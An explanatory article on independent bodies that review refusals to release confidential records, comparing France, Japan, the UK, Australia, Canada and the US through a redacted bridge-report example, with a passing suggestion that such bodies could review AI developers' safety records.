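# Independent review bodies for confidential records: their powers, the force of their opinions, and their use for AI safety records

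## What is an independent review body for confidential records?

An independent review body for confidential records is a board, commissioner or tribunal that examines another organisation's decision to keep records from the public. Most of these bodies were created under access-to-information laws, also called freedom-of-information laws, which require government offices to release their records unless the law gives a reason to withhold them. France has a commission of this kind, Canada has a single commissioner, and Japan has a board whose opinions ministries may legally decline to follow. These bodies mainly review government records, but Quebec's commission also hears disputes over private companies' refusals to release records, according to *Institutions Guaranteeing Access to Information* (2019), a comparison of member countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development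 (OECD). Companies that develop artificial intelligence also decide which parts of their safety records outsiders may read, and a body of the same design could in principle review those decisions.

### The unread sentence

Suppose that a transport ministry inspects a bridge and a local reporter asks for the inspection report. The ministry sends it with black bars over some of the words, so that one sentence reads:

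> Inspectors found that the [redacted] on the north span had worn to [redacted], and the contractor reopened the bridge after [redacted].

The ministry is the record-holder, the body that has the record and decided to withhold part of it. The reporter is the requester, who asked for the record and now challenges the refusal. The black bars mark redactions, which are passages removed from a document before its release. To justify them, the ministry must cite an exemption, a legal ground for withholding information, such as national security, personal data or trade secrets. In this example, it cites national security because a saboteur could use the report to find the bridge's weak point.

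That may be a good reason for the first bar, but it is a poor one for the third if the missing words are "two days". The reporter cannot tell which bars the reason justifies. She can argue that the public has an interest in safe bridges, but the ministry will agree and still say that these particular details are dangerous. She needs to show that the hidden words would not help a saboteur, and only someone who has read them can do that. Mendel (2017), in *Right to Information Oversight Bodies*, a paper for the World Bank, describes the playing field in such disputes as "anything but level" for this reason. The ministry can withhold more than it should at little risk, because the only party with a motive to object does not know what to object to.

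When a record is withheld, the usual remedy is to have someone with no stake in the outcome read it. In an in camera inspection, reviewers examine the record privately, without showing it to the requester or the public. Some procedures also give the requester an index that describes each withheld passage and the reason for withholding it.

### From referral to opinion

Someone, usually the requester, refers a case to the review body. The record-holder gives the reviewers the unredacted record, and they examine it in private and publish an opinion with reasons.

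France's Commission for Access to Government Documents (CADA) has all four, and the OECD study describes its procedure. After a refusal, a requester has two months to write to CADA, and must do so before going to an administrative court. CADA then asks the administration for the disputed documents and its reasons, and the administration must supply the documents by a deadline that the commission's chair sets. A rapporteur, who prepares the case, studies the file and may telephone or visit the administration. The commission meets twice a month behind closed doors, and in the most sensitive cases the chair can ask the administration to take part in an advisory role. CADA then sends both sides a letter with its opinion and the grounds for it. The opinion may favour release, favour it on conditions, or oppose it. CADA has one month to complete the whole process.

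France carries out the publication element least fully. At the time of the OECD study, CADA's database held about 70,000 opinions and recommendations, and the public could consult about 6,000 of them, chosen as the most representative.

A review body without the power to demand the record would have to rely on the ministry's description of it, as the reporter does. If the body read the record aloud in open session, the review itself would make the record public. If the reviewers gave no reasons, the reporter would be left with a second unexplained decision.

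Many cases end before a formal investigation. In *Insight on Oversight*, Holsen and Pasquier (2012) compared ten information commissioners, as specialised review bodies are most often called, and found that many first try to settle disputes informally. The British commissioner closed more than half of its 3,374 appeals in 2009–2010 before any formal investigation, and the Irish commissioner settled 28% of the 301 cases it received in 2010. Most of these offices conduct formal investigations on paper, but India's Central Information Commission hears both sides in person. The Swiss commissioner tries mediation and writes a recommendation if it fails.

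### How a review body differs from its neighbours

Several other institutions examine confidential records and are easily mistaken for review bodies. They differ in who appoints the reviewers, what the reviewers may see, and what happens after they reach a conclusion.

| Institution | Who appoints it | What it may see | What its conclusion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review body | Usually the head of state, the government or parliament, under a statute | The withheld record, which it can demand | Recommends or orders release, or upholds the refusal |
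| Internal review | The record-holder, from its own staff | Everything, since the record is already in the building | Confirms or replaces the first decision |
| Court | The state, as part of the judiciary | What the parties file, and the record itself where the law lets a judge inspect it | Binds the parties, subject to appeal |
| Ombudsman | Usually parliament | Government files, for complaints of every kind | Usually recommends a remedy |
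| Regulator | The government, under a statute | What its statute lets it demand from those it supervises | Finds breaches of the rules and may penalise them |
| Paid auditor | The organisation under audit, by contract | What the contract provides | Goes to the client, who often decides what to publish |

Real institutions can fit more than one of these rows. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner reviews refusals under the freedom-of-information law and also regulates how organisations handle personal data. Information commissioners grew out of ombudsmen, the first of which Sweden created in 1809 to take complaints against the bureaucracy. According to Holsen and Pasquier, nearly all access laws before Canada's gave disputes over records to an existing ombudsman. Canada set up the first office titled information commissioner in 1983.

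Review bodies also vary in how independent they are. In India the president appoints the commissioners on the advice of a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and a minister the prime minister picks, so the government has two of the three votes. Mendel reports that observers have found the process fair in practice, but also that in early 2016 only one of the eleven central commissioners came from outside the civil service and public sector. When he wrote, the review body's budget in Canada, India and the United Kingdom passed through a government department, though none of the people he interviewed could point to direct political interference through the budget. A paid auditor is less independent than any of these bodies, because the organisation under audit chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year.

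### Reviewing the refusal and reviewing the conduct

Suppose the third bar in the bridge report covers the words "no repairs". Reviewers who read this learn something alarming about the contractor, but their job is to decide whether the ministry may withhold it. They might decide that the first bar hides a real vulnerability and should stay, and that the other two should go. That would completely answer the case, even if they said nothing about whether the contractor was negligent.

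Whether a record-holder rightly withheld a record is a separate question from whether the people described in it behaved well. A ministry may wrongly withhold a report that describes no misconduct, out of habit or caution, and it may be right to withhold one that describes a scandal. A ruling that upholds a redaction therefore does not clear the people in the record of wrongdoing, and an organisation that advertised it as doing so would mislead its readers.

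The two tasks overlap because some exemptions carry a public interest test, under which the record-holder must weigh the public's interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. If the hidden words reveal a danger to everyone who crosses the bridge, that counts heavily for release, and the reviewers have to judge how serious the danger is, but only as far as the weighing requires. An ombudsman can go further, because its remit covers illegal or unjust administration in general. Some review bodies, such as India's commissions, can also punish officials who obstruct requests, but that penalty is for how the official treated the requester and does not affect the contractor.

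### Why legislatures did not leave it to the courts

Courts can review confidential records, since judges are independent and can often inspect documents privately. Legislatures added administrative bodies mainly because litigation is expensive and slow, and because few judges see enough of these cases to become good at them.

The United States shows the difficulty, because its Freedom of Information Act of 1966 relied on the federal courts. Vaughn's *Administrative Alternatives and the Federal Freedom of Information Act* (1984) reports that the median case took three months in the year to June 1976 and eight months in the year to June 1981, when one case in ten lasted more than 23 months. Appeals took additional time. Congress had given agencies only ten working days to answer a request. Vaughn argued that requesters who expected to eventually get most of the papers had little to gain by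 suing, so agencies had no incentive to find faster methods. He looked to Connecticut and New York, which had set up their own administrative bodies, for a model the federal government could copy.

Expertise was also a problem. Cases were scattered across many district courts, which interpreted the Act differently. In 1974 Congress let requesters from anywhere in the country sue in the District of Columbia, partly so that they could use a court with experience of the Act. A specialised office concentrates expertise further, because its staff handle only access disputes. According to Holsen and Pasquier, this makes rulings more consistent.

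Another reason is that a commissioner's staff can investigate. Courts in most countries rely on each side to expose the weak points in the other's case, which is hard for a reporter who has not read the sentence in dispute. An investigator can read the record and ask the ministry the questions the reporter would have asked had she known to ask them. This seems to me the best of the arguments, although it supports any reviewer who investigates, whatever the office is called. The claims that review is cheaper and faster are less certain. Mendel reports a warning from Laura Neuman, who studied enforcement for the World Bank, that even bodies that can only make recommendations can become formalistic and slow.

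### How common the bodies are

In 2025, 141 countries and territories had a legal guarantee of access to information, according to the United Nations. The OECD notes that international law does not expressly require them to create a review body. In 2002, the Council of Europe recommended only review by a court or another independent and impartial body. Holsen and Pasquier found that, of the roughly 90 countries with access laws in 2011, about a third had given enforcement to an information commission or commissioner and somewhat fewer to an ombudsman. The rest used a tribunal, the courts or an administrative office.

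The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* gives a newer count, with data for 2025. It found that 69% of member countries (25 of the 36 that supplied data) and 79% of partner countries (19 of 24) had a supervisory body for public information. Japan and Switzerland supplied no data, though both have review bodies. In 19 of the 36 member countries, the supervisory body had recorded inspections in the last full year, and in eight it had imposed sanctions.

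These percentages are at best a rough guide, because a supervisory body does not have to review refusals. It can be a central government authority that monitors how offices apply the law, and the United Nations treats oversight and deciding appeals as separate functions. The United States is on the OECD's 2026 list, but the 2019 study found no federal mechanism there beyond an agency's own internal appeal. Denmark and Norway are not on the list, although both have ombudsmen who can review refusals.

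The RTI (right to information) Rating, an index of access laws, is more relevant. Its *By Indicator detail* includes a score for whether requesters can appeal to an independent administrative body. But the scoring is generous and based on the wording of statutes. As of July 2026, Afghanistan and Brazil both had full marks, although one of the two appeal bodies that the index credits in Brazil is a commission that includes government ministers.

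The bodies also vary in size and in whether their decisions are binding. Eight of the ten offices that Holsen and Pasquier studied had a single commissioner, whereas Mendel found multi-member commissions far more common worldwide. These findings can both be right because established democracies tend to choose a single commissioner, and most of the ten offices were in established democracies. The OECD study found that most review bodies in its member countries give non-binding opinions, while the RTI Rating scored the decisions of bodies in at least 33 countries as binding in November 2025.

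The index classes the decisions of Hungary's review authority as binding, while the OECD's table classes them as non-binding. The provision the index quotes requires record-holders to answer the authority's demands during an investigation. A ministry must therefore show the record to the reviewers, but the provision does not determine whether the ministry must release it to anyone else.

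## How does Japan's review board examine a refusal to disclose?

Japan's national government had no legal duty to disclose its records until April 2001, when its disclosure law took effect. Local governments adopted disclosure rules earlier. Miyake, a lawyer who campaigned for the national law, dates the first local ordinance to 1982 in *The Information Disclosure Law and the Development of Democracy in Japan* (2024). He describes how activists in the 1990s used such ordinances to expose prefectures' spending on food and drink for officials. The national law came with a review body, now called the Information Disclosure and Personal Information Protection Review Board. Its opinions are advisory, but no ministry may withhold a disputed record from it.

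Suppose the bridge with the worn north span is in Japan, and the transport ministry has sent the reporter its inspection report with three passages blacked out.

### From refusal to referral

The reporter's request falls under the *Act on Access to Information Held by Administrative Organs* (1999). Anyone may file a request. The ministry has 30 days to decide, or 60 if it has good reason, and can take longer for very large requests. It must release the record except for information in six categories: personal details, business information, security and diplomacy, policing, internal deliberations, and government operations. If it can easily separate the exempt passages, it normally has to release the rest.

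The test that reviewers apply depends on the exemption. Business information is exempt if its release is likely to harm a company's legitimate interests, and reviewers can judge that for themselves. Security and policing information is exempt if the head of the agency has "adequate grounds" to find that release is likely to do harm. Reviewers of the bridge report would therefore ask whether the minister had adequate grounds to fear sabotage, which is an easier test for the ministry to pass. The exemptions for personal and business information do not apply when disclosure is necessary to protect someone's life, health, livelihood or property. The security exemption has no such exception, although the minister may choose to release exempt information if the public interest particularly requires it.

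The reporter appeals to the ministry that refused her, but the ministry must consult the board before it rules. The Act exempts appeals that are legally invalid, and appeals that the ministry grants in full by releasing everything, provided that no third party, such as the contractor, has objected in writing. A ministry that wants to keep even one of its three bars therefore has to send the case to the board and tell the reporter it has done so. In France, the requester has to write to the review body herself.

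The Act sets no deadline for the referral, so an agency that cannot avoid review can still postpone it, and some take years. In the year to March 2025, the board criticised late referral in 122 of its reports. In one of those cases, the agency referred the appeal 5 years and 10 months after it was made, and the board found nothing in the appeal that could explain the delay.

After a case reaches the board, the requester receives a copy of the agency's letter of explanation and replies with a written opinion, according to a flow chart in the Cabinet Office's *Information Disclosure and Personal Information Protection Review Board*.

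### What the panel may see

The board's powers come from a separate statute, Act No. 60 of 2003, which established the board in its present form. Under Article 9, the board may require the ministry to present the disputed record whenever it considers this necessary, and the ministry may not refuse. The article makes no exception for defence or diplomatic records. It also bars everyone, including the person who requested the record, from asking the board to disclose it. Article 14 closes the proceedings to the public.

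A ministry's most likely objection to showing anyone the record is that it might leak. The Act addresses this risk through rules on the board's members. The board has 15 members, of whom at most five may work full time. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament. If the Diet is not sitting, the prime minister may fill a vacancy without consent, but must dismiss the appointee at once if the houses later withhold approval. Members may not hold party office or campaign, and they must keep the secrets they learn, even after leaving the board. Under the Act as the Diet passed it in 2003, a member who leaks faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

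The prime minister can dismiss a member only for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, and only with the consent of both houses. This protects members fairly well during a term. But terms last only three years and are renewable, so a member who hopes to stay on depends on the prime minister for reappointment.

English-speaking readers will often find these rules under different article numbers. The board began in 2001 as the Information Disclosure Review Board, with 12 members, and the rules governing it were part of the disclosure law. Katsuya Uga's English translation, made for the ministry in charge of the law, dates from that period. It places the rules on referral and the board's procedure in Articles 18 to 34 and gives the maximum fine for a leak as 300,000 yen. The 2003 Act moved the rules on the board into a separate statute, which is not available in English on the government's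 Japanese Law Translation website.

Three members examine each case and may assign one of the three to read the record. The panel can also question people who know the facts, commission expert opinions, and order the ministry to summarize the withheld contents, arranged as the panel specifies. This summary is Japan's version of the index of withheld material. Each side may ask to see what the other has submitted, and the board can refuse only if it needs to protect a third party or has another good reason. The requester cannot see the record itself during the review.

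According to the board's minutes, the three members of one such panel met from 1:30 to 6:10 p.m. on 15 July 2026. The new cases from the defence ministry included redacted papers on the decision to have Japanese troops protect American forces' weapons, and redacted research on operations against guerrillas and commandos. Another case concerned a file of other people's disclosure requests.

### From report to ruling

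When the panel has finished, the board reports to the ministry, sends the requester a copy and publishes the substance of the report. Unlike French practice, the Act does not limit publication to representative cases.

The ministry then rules on the appeal. The law requires it to consult the board but not to agree with it, though agencies usually follow the board's reports. If the ministry keeps all three bars, the reporter can ask a court to set aside the original refusal or the appeal ruling.

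### One year of cases

The board's annual report, *令和６年度の調査審議等の状況*, covers April 2024 to March 2025. Agencies referred 2,000 cases and the board issued 1,585 reports. About four-fifths of the reports concerned the disclosure laws. The rest concerned people who wanted to see or correct the data an agency held about them, or to stop its use.

The board found the agency wholly or partly wrong in about 27% of its reports. Its annual report gives the number of such reports as 423 in some places and 424 in others; the breakdown below adds up to 423.

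| What the two sides disputed | Reports | Agency wholly wrong | Agency partly wrong | Agency right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the record existed | 256 | 29 | 2 | 225 |
| A refusal to say whether the record existed | 83 | 18 | 4 | 61 |
| Which records the request covered | 189 | 25 | 15 | 149 |
| Whether the law applied to the record at all | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Everything else, including exemptions | 1,037 | 43 | 285 | 709 |

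Most disputes over redactions fall in the last row, where the board found the agency wholly wrong in only 4% of reports and partly wrong in 27%. When the board disagrees with an agency, it usually finds that some redactions should be removed and the others kept.

The 27% covers only refusals that someone appealed, so it is not an estimate of how often Japanese agencies withhold too much. An appeal can also lead an agency to reconsider before the board gives its opinion. In one pair of cases, an agency withheld an entire document, offered to release part of it after the appeal, and then found more it could release when it looked again. The board remarked that the agency had not considered the matter properly the first time.

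The board recorded a private inspection in 888 of the 1,585 cases, or 56%. In many of the others, there was nothing to inspect, or the record was a standard form whose headings were enough to decide the case. The board made little use of its other powers. It received no formal index of withheld material, though agencies sometimes supply a summary voluntarily or at the request of the board's staff. It heard no requester in person, although the Act entitles requesters to speak unless the board thinks it unnecessary. It recorded no oral explanation from an agency, and it has not recorded an outside witness since the year to March 2014. In practice, the procedure consists of two sets of written arguments and a private reading of the record.

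The panels cannot spend long on that reading. The board's five panels held 152 sittings in the year, and each case came up at an average of 1.7 of them, sometimes only for the panel to decide to call for the record. Each sitting therefore covered about 18 cases on average. If every sitting lasted as long as the one in July 2026, a panel would have about 15 minutes per case. Panels can take similar cases together, and members may read papers beforehand, so the actual time per case could be much longer. Even so, the members must rely heavily on the staff who prepare the files.

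The average case took 206.5 days. The fastest took 50 days and the slowest took 2,176, or nearly six years. These figures exclude the time an agency spent before referring the case. The board's backlog grew by about 370 cases in the year to March 2025, reaching 1,815, which is more than the board completes in a year. Referrals do not appear to have slowed since. At the July 2026 sitting, one of the defence ministry's cases was number 886 in that year's series for government agencies, when the year was little more than half over. Agencies made 1,490 referrals of that type in the whole year to March 2025.

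Many of the board's criticisms concern the reasons agencies give for refusing. In 20 reports it found a decision unlawful because the reasons were inadequate, and in 56 it commented on how the agency had presented its reasons. Some agencies had only copied out the wording of the exemption. This gives the requester no reasoning to argue against, so the panel has to make up for the missing argument when it reads the record in private.

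### When there is nothing to read

In 256 of the year's reports, the only dispute was whether the record existed. The agency had told the requester that it held no such record, so the panel had no record to examine. The panel can ask how the agency searched and consider whether its explanation is plausible, but it cannot search the agency's files itself.

The board found the agency wholly wrong in 29 of these cases, including some in which it concluded that the record did exist. In a related case, an agency failed to identify a document it held when the request arrived, then defended its decision before the board. The board called this conduct extremely insincere and said it had obstructed the review.

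In other cases the board can only express doubt. One requester wanted a ministry's internal papers on a revision of welfare benefits. The board thought officials would normally have briefed their superiors on such an important change. The ministry still had the files from the period but said a search had not found the papers. The board urged it to keep better records. In another case, a tax authority had destroyed a file before its extended retention period ended, so the board could not inspect it.

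The board upheld the agency in 225 of these 256 cases, or 88%. When a panel upholds an agency's statement that no record exists, it has mostly found no reason to disbelieve the agency. The 88% is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than the same rate would be in disputes over redactions, where a panel that upholds the agency has usually seen the withheld text.

An agency may also refuse to say whether it has a record if a yes or no would reveal exempt information. The standard example is a request for a named official's disciplinary file. If the agency replies that the file is exempt, it confirms that the official has a disciplinary file.

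When an agency refuses to say whether a record exists, the panel can often decide the case without reading any records, because it has to judge what an answer would reveal, and that depends mainly on how the request was worded. The board rejected the refusal wholly or partly in 22 of 83 such cases. One case shows how an agency can exploit this dependence on wording. When a requester asked Kyushu University for records about disciplined staff without naming anyone, the university asked the requester to add a name, which could have entitled it to refuse to say whether the records existed. The board said that agencies should avoid steering requesters in this way. When the board rejects a refusal, it decides only that the agency must say whether the record exists. If it does, the agency may still have grounds to withhold its contents.

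### Why a court could not do the same

Judges in many countries can read a withheld record in private, but Japan's Supreme Court ruled on 15 January 2009 that judges in disclosure lawsuits may not do so unless a statute expressly allows it. In *情報公開訴訟におけるインカメラ審理の可否*, an article on whether such inspection is permissible, Yasui explains how the question arose. The disclosure law has no provision on in camera inspection by courts, so the plaintiff applied under the ordinary rules of evidence for an order that would make the government present the documents for inspection. In substance, this meant a private reading by the judges. The Court held that taking evidence in this way would violate a basic principle of civil procedure.

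The principle is that a judgment may rest only on evidence that both sides have been able to examine and challenge. If a judge read the bridge report in private, the reporter could not argue about its contents, and the ministry could not quote them in its defence without revealing them. The losing side would struggle to explain on appeal what the judge had got wrong.

This objection does not apply to the board, because the Diet expressly gave it the power that the Court found judges lacked. The board's report also leaves the ruling to the ministry, and the requester can still go to court, so she does not finally lose her case on evidence she has never seen.

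Under the 2009 decision, the Diet could still pass a law giving courts the same power. In *情報公開訴訟におけるインカメラ審理*, a study of in camera inspection in these lawsuits, Murakami (2011) considers whether such a law would conflict with the constitutional requirement of public trials or with the basic principles of litigation, and how the Diet might draft one. The disclosure law, as amended up to 2021, still has no such provision.

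Japan's review board can read the disputed record but cannot order its release. A court can set aside the refusal, but it must decide the case without reading the record. The board's inspection is probably the only time anyone outside the government reads the record, so the board's report matters more than its advisory status suggests. A requester who sues can show the report to the judge, who otherwise relies mainly on the government's description.

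Courts can still overturn refusals without reading the withheld records. The Supreme Court's judgment on the police registers (June 2025) concerned 122 registers in which the National Police Agency listed its files of personal data. The agency had released parts of each register and withheld the rest under the security and policing exemptions. All the registers used the same form, which the judges could reason about even though they could not read the withheld entries. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling on some of the withheld parts and sent them back to the Tokyo High Court, where the judges are not allowed to read them either.

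## What can a review body force a record-holder to produce?

Japanese ministries may not refuse to show the review board a disputed record, but the board cannot search their files for one they leave out. An access law can grant one of these powers without the other. Suppose a ministry produces a bridge report that mentions a contractor's repair log, but does not produce the log. Reviewers might demand the log by name, make the ministry search for it, enter the ministry to look for it themselves, question the engineer who kept it, or seek a penalty if the ministry refuses to produce it. The information commissioners of the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada each have a different combination of these powers.

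### Five powers

All three commissioners can demand a named document. In Australia, section 55R of the access law lets the commissioner require a person to "produce to the Information Commissioner a document specified by the notice", as quoted by the RTI Rating. The commissioner must have reason to believe that the person holds a relevant document. The British commissioner can serve an information notice under section 51 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*. The notice can require an authority to supply information by a set date and in a set form, so the commissioner can ask for a list of documents as well as the documents themselves. It also covers unrecorded information, so officials may have to write down what they know. But the authority can appeal to a tribunal against the notice, and it need not supply the information until the appeal ends.

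Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) is worded more broadly. Under section 36, the commissioner may examine any record that falls under the Act's access provisions, and "no such record may be withheld from the Commissioner on any grounds". India's law uses almost the same words.

The power to order a search is different from the power to demand a known document, because reviewers may not know what the document is called or whether it still exists. Australia's *Freedom of Information Act 1982* (2010) has a section on "further searches for a document", which lets the commissioner order an agency to search again. The British and Canadian provisions on investigations have no direct equivalent, but the British commissioner can demand an account of how the authority searched, and Canadian investigators can look for the document themselves. A weakness of ordered searches is that the record-holder's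 own staff carry them out.

The three countries differ most on entry. The Canadian commissioner may "enter any premises occupied by any government institution", after meeting its security requirements, and copy relevant records found there. In Australia, the commissioner's staff may enter only if the head of the agency consents. They must first tell the head that he or she may refuse, and must leave when asked. The RTI Rating still gives Australia full marks for inspection powers. Cyprus gets the same score, though a commissioner there who has reasonable cause to suspect a breach may enter without notice and seize documents. The British Act requires a warrant for entry. Its third schedule also sets out matters exempt from inspection and seizure, according to the headings in vLex's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*.

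The Canadian commissioner can also summon people and compel them "to give oral or written evidence on oath", with the powers of a superior court, and may accept evidence that a court would not admit. During a visit, investigators may "converse in private with any person" on the premises. These conversations may be more useful than the summons, because an engineer can mention a log that a ministry's written reply, which managers and lawyers usually review, might leave out.

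Penalties for refusal vary widely. The British commissioner can certify to the High Court that an authority has ignored a notice, and the court may then treat the authority as if it had committed contempt of court. A knowingly or recklessly false reply to an information notice counts as ignoring it. In Australia, failure to comply with a section 55R notice is an offence. In Canada, the *Access to Information Act* sets a maximum fine of 1,000 Canadian dollars for obstructing the commissioner. Under the same Act, anyone who destroys, falsifies or conceals a record to deny access faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, or both.

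British commissioners have rarely used the contempt procedure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Failure to comply with FOI notice is contempt of court* (2022) that there had been no certification to the High Court between 2005 and "recently". The firm attributed this to authorities never wanting to risk contempt, but the absence of cases could also mean that commissioners were reluctant to start one. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals from the commissioner, has a similar power. In 2025 it sent the Upper Tribunal a case about failure to comply with its own decision and a later order.

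### Limits on access, and who applies them

Canada's rule that no record may be withheld from the commissioner covers only records to which the access provisions apply. Whoever decides that the provisions do not apply to a record therefore also decides whether the commissioner may read it.

| Limit | Effect on the review | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet papers, Canada | The commissioner cannot demand them, usually for 20 years | The government |
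| Security certificate, Canada | The investigation ends | The attorney general |
| Security certificate, UK | The exemption applies unless a tribunal quashes the certificate | A minister, subject to appeal |
| Legal advice, Canada | The commissioner can read it only if the institution cited privilege | The institution, through its choice of exemption |
| Legal advice, UK | The commissioner cannot demand advice about the access law itself | The authority at first, then a tribunal on appeal |
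| Security and Cabinet papers, Australia | The commissioner must consider other evidence first | The commissioner |

Canada's *Access to Information Act* has a broad exclusion for Cabinet papers. It covers proposals to Cabinet, agendas, ministers' discussions of policy, briefings for those discussions, draft laws, and any record that contains information about the contents of these papers. If officials had briefed ministers on the worn bridge, the commissioner could not make the ministry produce the briefing or an email that summarised it. The commissioner should still be able to obtain the repair log, but might have to take the ministry's word on which papers are excluded.

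The section does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether a paper qualifies. Under another statute, the Canada Evidence Act, a minister or the Clerk of the Privy Council (the country's most senior civil servant) can certify that information is a Cabinet confidence. A court or other body with power to compel evidence must then refuse disclosure without examining the information. A court can check whether the certificate is valid on its face, but only the government reads the papers.

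If Canada's attorney general issues a security certificate after a requester has complained, the certificate also ends all proceedings under the access provisions, including any judicial review. The commissioner must return the information within ten days of the certificate's publication.

British certificates are more open to challenge. The commissioner or the requester can appeal to a tribunal. If a minister has certified that national security requires an exemption, the tribunal can quash the certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds. If the certificate states that information came from or relates to the intelligence services, the tribunal can decide for itself whether that is true. Nobody can use the Act to request records from the main intelligence services, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, because it doesn't cover them. The exemption for information from or about them protects such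 information when other departments hold it, and it has no public interest test.

Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, is a narrower obstacle in Britain than in Canada. A British authority may withhold from the commissioner only advice about its position under the access law and papers for proceedings under that law. It would have to give the commissioner advice on the bridge contract, even if the public could not see it. The Canadian commissioner may read privileged material only when the institution has cited privilege as grounds for refusing to release it. On that wording, a ministry that withheld the same advice under a different exemption could also keep it from the commissioner. Under Canada's Act, showing a record to the commissioner does not waive privilege, so lawyers have one less reason to resist.

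Australia has a separate rule for national security and Cabinet documents. The commissioner first considers other evidence, such as a sworn statement from the agency, and may call for the document only if that evidence does not establish the exemption. The RTI Rating treats this rule as merely procedural. That seems too generous, because a statement the commissioner finds convincing can settle the case without the commissioner reading the document. Greece's rule is stricter, since officials can cite secrecy against the ombudsman in matters of defence, state security and international relations. The RTI Rating still gives Greece full marks for the power to review classified documents.

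Governments justify these limits by the danger of a leak, but a law can also reduce that danger by restricting who reads the record. In Canada, the commissioner may delegate complaints about defence and certain foreign-affairs records only to an assistant commissioner or to specially designated staff, who are limited to eight unless a minister approves more. Everyone who handles a case must meet the same security requirements as the officials who normally see the information. Japan's board has no exception for defence or diplomatic records. These examples weaken the case for keeping whole categories of records from reviewers, but they do not address cases where a foreign government shares intelligence on condition that nobody else reads it.

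### Records that the reviewers do not know about

Even a power without exceptions fails if the reviewers do not know that a record exists. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Paul Kennedy, who had chaired the commission for public complaints against the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, told Canadian parliamentarians that until about 2004 the police could look at material, assume it was privileged, and never tell the commission they had it. He said a court case then required the police to tell the commission when they were withholding classified or privileged material.

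Kennedy was arguing for stronger powers, so he had a reason to stress the worst of the old practice. But however often the police did this, a review body can still miss records it doesn't know about. An Australian commissioner needs a reason to believe that someone holds a relevant document before demanding it. A Canadian commissioner may examine almost anything but still has to know what to ask for, and prosecutors can act on concealment only if someone notices it. Japan's board faces the same difficulty whenever an agency says it doesn't hold the requested record.

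The simplest remedy is to make the record-holder list every record the request covers and give its reason for each one it withholds. The court case that Kennedy described had part of this effect, because it allowed the commission to challenge a refusal by the police. A British commissioner could use an information notice to demand such a list, and a knowingly or recklessly false list could lead to contempt proceedings. Kennedy wanted to go further and proposed that the police give the reviewers everything and mark the classified passages, which the reviewers would leave out of their published report.

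A list's accuracy depends on the honesty of the officials who write it, so reviewers also need a way to test it. They can compare it with references in the documents they already have, such as the bridge report's mention of a repair log. They can then order a further search or, where the law allows entry, look through the files themselves. Even a few such checks might discourage omissions if officials could not predict which files the reviewers would open.

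A list or a search cannot recover a record the authority has destroyed. British law leaves a gap here, because a request covers the information the authority holds when the request arrives, but the authority may take account of later deletions that would have happened anyway. If the ministry's system automatically erased emails after 90 days, the Act would not by itself oblige the ministry to suspend it. A government code of practice gives guidance on keeping and destroying records, but the commissioner can only recommend that an authority follow it. India's commission can require changes to how an authority manages and destroys its records. Canada's criminal penalty applies only if someone meant to deny access, which would be hard to prove against an official who left an automatic deletion schedule running. A duty to preserve everything relevant once a request arrives would avoid the question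 of intent.

The remaining safeguard is an employee who knows about the record and is willing to mention it. In Canada, evidence given to the commissioner is generally inadmissible against the witness in other proceedings, with exceptions such as a prosecution for perjury. Information supplied in good faith during an investigation is also privileged against libel claims. Neither rule would stop a manager from demoting the employee for mentioning the record. Protection from reprisals has to come from whistleblower law, which in Canada is a separate statute, the Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act.

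### An American office without these powers

The US Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), part of the National Archives, has none of these powers. It mediates between federal agencies and people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Participation is voluntary, and OGIS states that it cannot compel an agency to release records. Agencies do not have to show it the unredacted record either, according to Federal News Network's *Does the government need a FOIA enforcer?* (August 2022). In the bridge case, an OGIS mediator could ask the ministry for a better explanation but could not check whether it was true. A requester who wants an outsider to read the record has to sue, and a federal judge may then inspect it in camera.

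A working group of the FOIA Advisory Committee (2022), which advises the head of the National Archives, asked Congress to let OGIS inspect records in camera and make binding decisions. The group, which had interviewed 40 experts in the United States and abroad, wanted to help ordinary people obtain records without the cost and delay of a lawsuit. Federal News Network reported that FOIA litigation had cost agencies more than $38 million the previous year. David Cuillier, a journalism professor who helped lead the group, said that many requesters with a good case give up because they cannot afford a lawyer.

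The committee suggested Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records as the model. A requester who is refused a record there has 15 business days to complain. If mediation fails, an official issues a binding decision, usually within 30 days and otherwise within 60. The working group found that about 3% of these decisions are challenged in court. That is encouraging, although some losing requesters may accept a decision because they cannot afford to challenge it.

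The committee approved the proposal for binding decisions by 12 votes to 3, with the members from the FBI, the Department of Commerce and the Environmental Protection Agency voting against it. Alina Semo, who directed OGIS and chaired the committee, abstained. Her office argued that a role in enforcement would erode the trust that lets agencies and requesters speak frankly to it. This is a reasonable worry about an office that mediates and then rules on the same case, but many information commissioners elsewhere settle disputes informally and also have stronger powers. The objection applies less to a power of inspection alone, because OGIS could read a record and still only advise, as Japan's board does.

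The committee also had not settled whether requesters would have to go to OGIS before suing, or who would pay for a requester's defence if an agency challenged an OGIS decision in court. It therefore voted unanimously for a feasibility study.

The proposal has been on hold ever since, pending that study. The acting archivist deferred four recommendations on binding decisions, in camera inspection and OGIS's funding until the study is complete. On 14 April 2026, OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Recommendations Dashboard* still listed the study as "pending", which it uses for work that has not started.

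In July 2026, a final draft of the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* repeated the committee's support for exploring the new powers and asked Congress to fund a study, without assuming what the study would conclude. OGIS would need more than new legal powers to take on this work. It has only ten staff, the same number as in 2022, while the number of people it helps each year has grown to about 6,000. In fiscal year 2021, it handled about 4,200 requests for assistance.

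The same draft proposes that Congress create a specialised FOIA court. Requesters filed 889 FOIA lawsuits in the 2024 fiscal year, more than three-quarters of them in the federal district court in Washington. Expert judges would then hear these cases, but a requester would still have to sue before anyone outside the agency could read the record.

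## How can a closed hearing be fair to the side kept outside?

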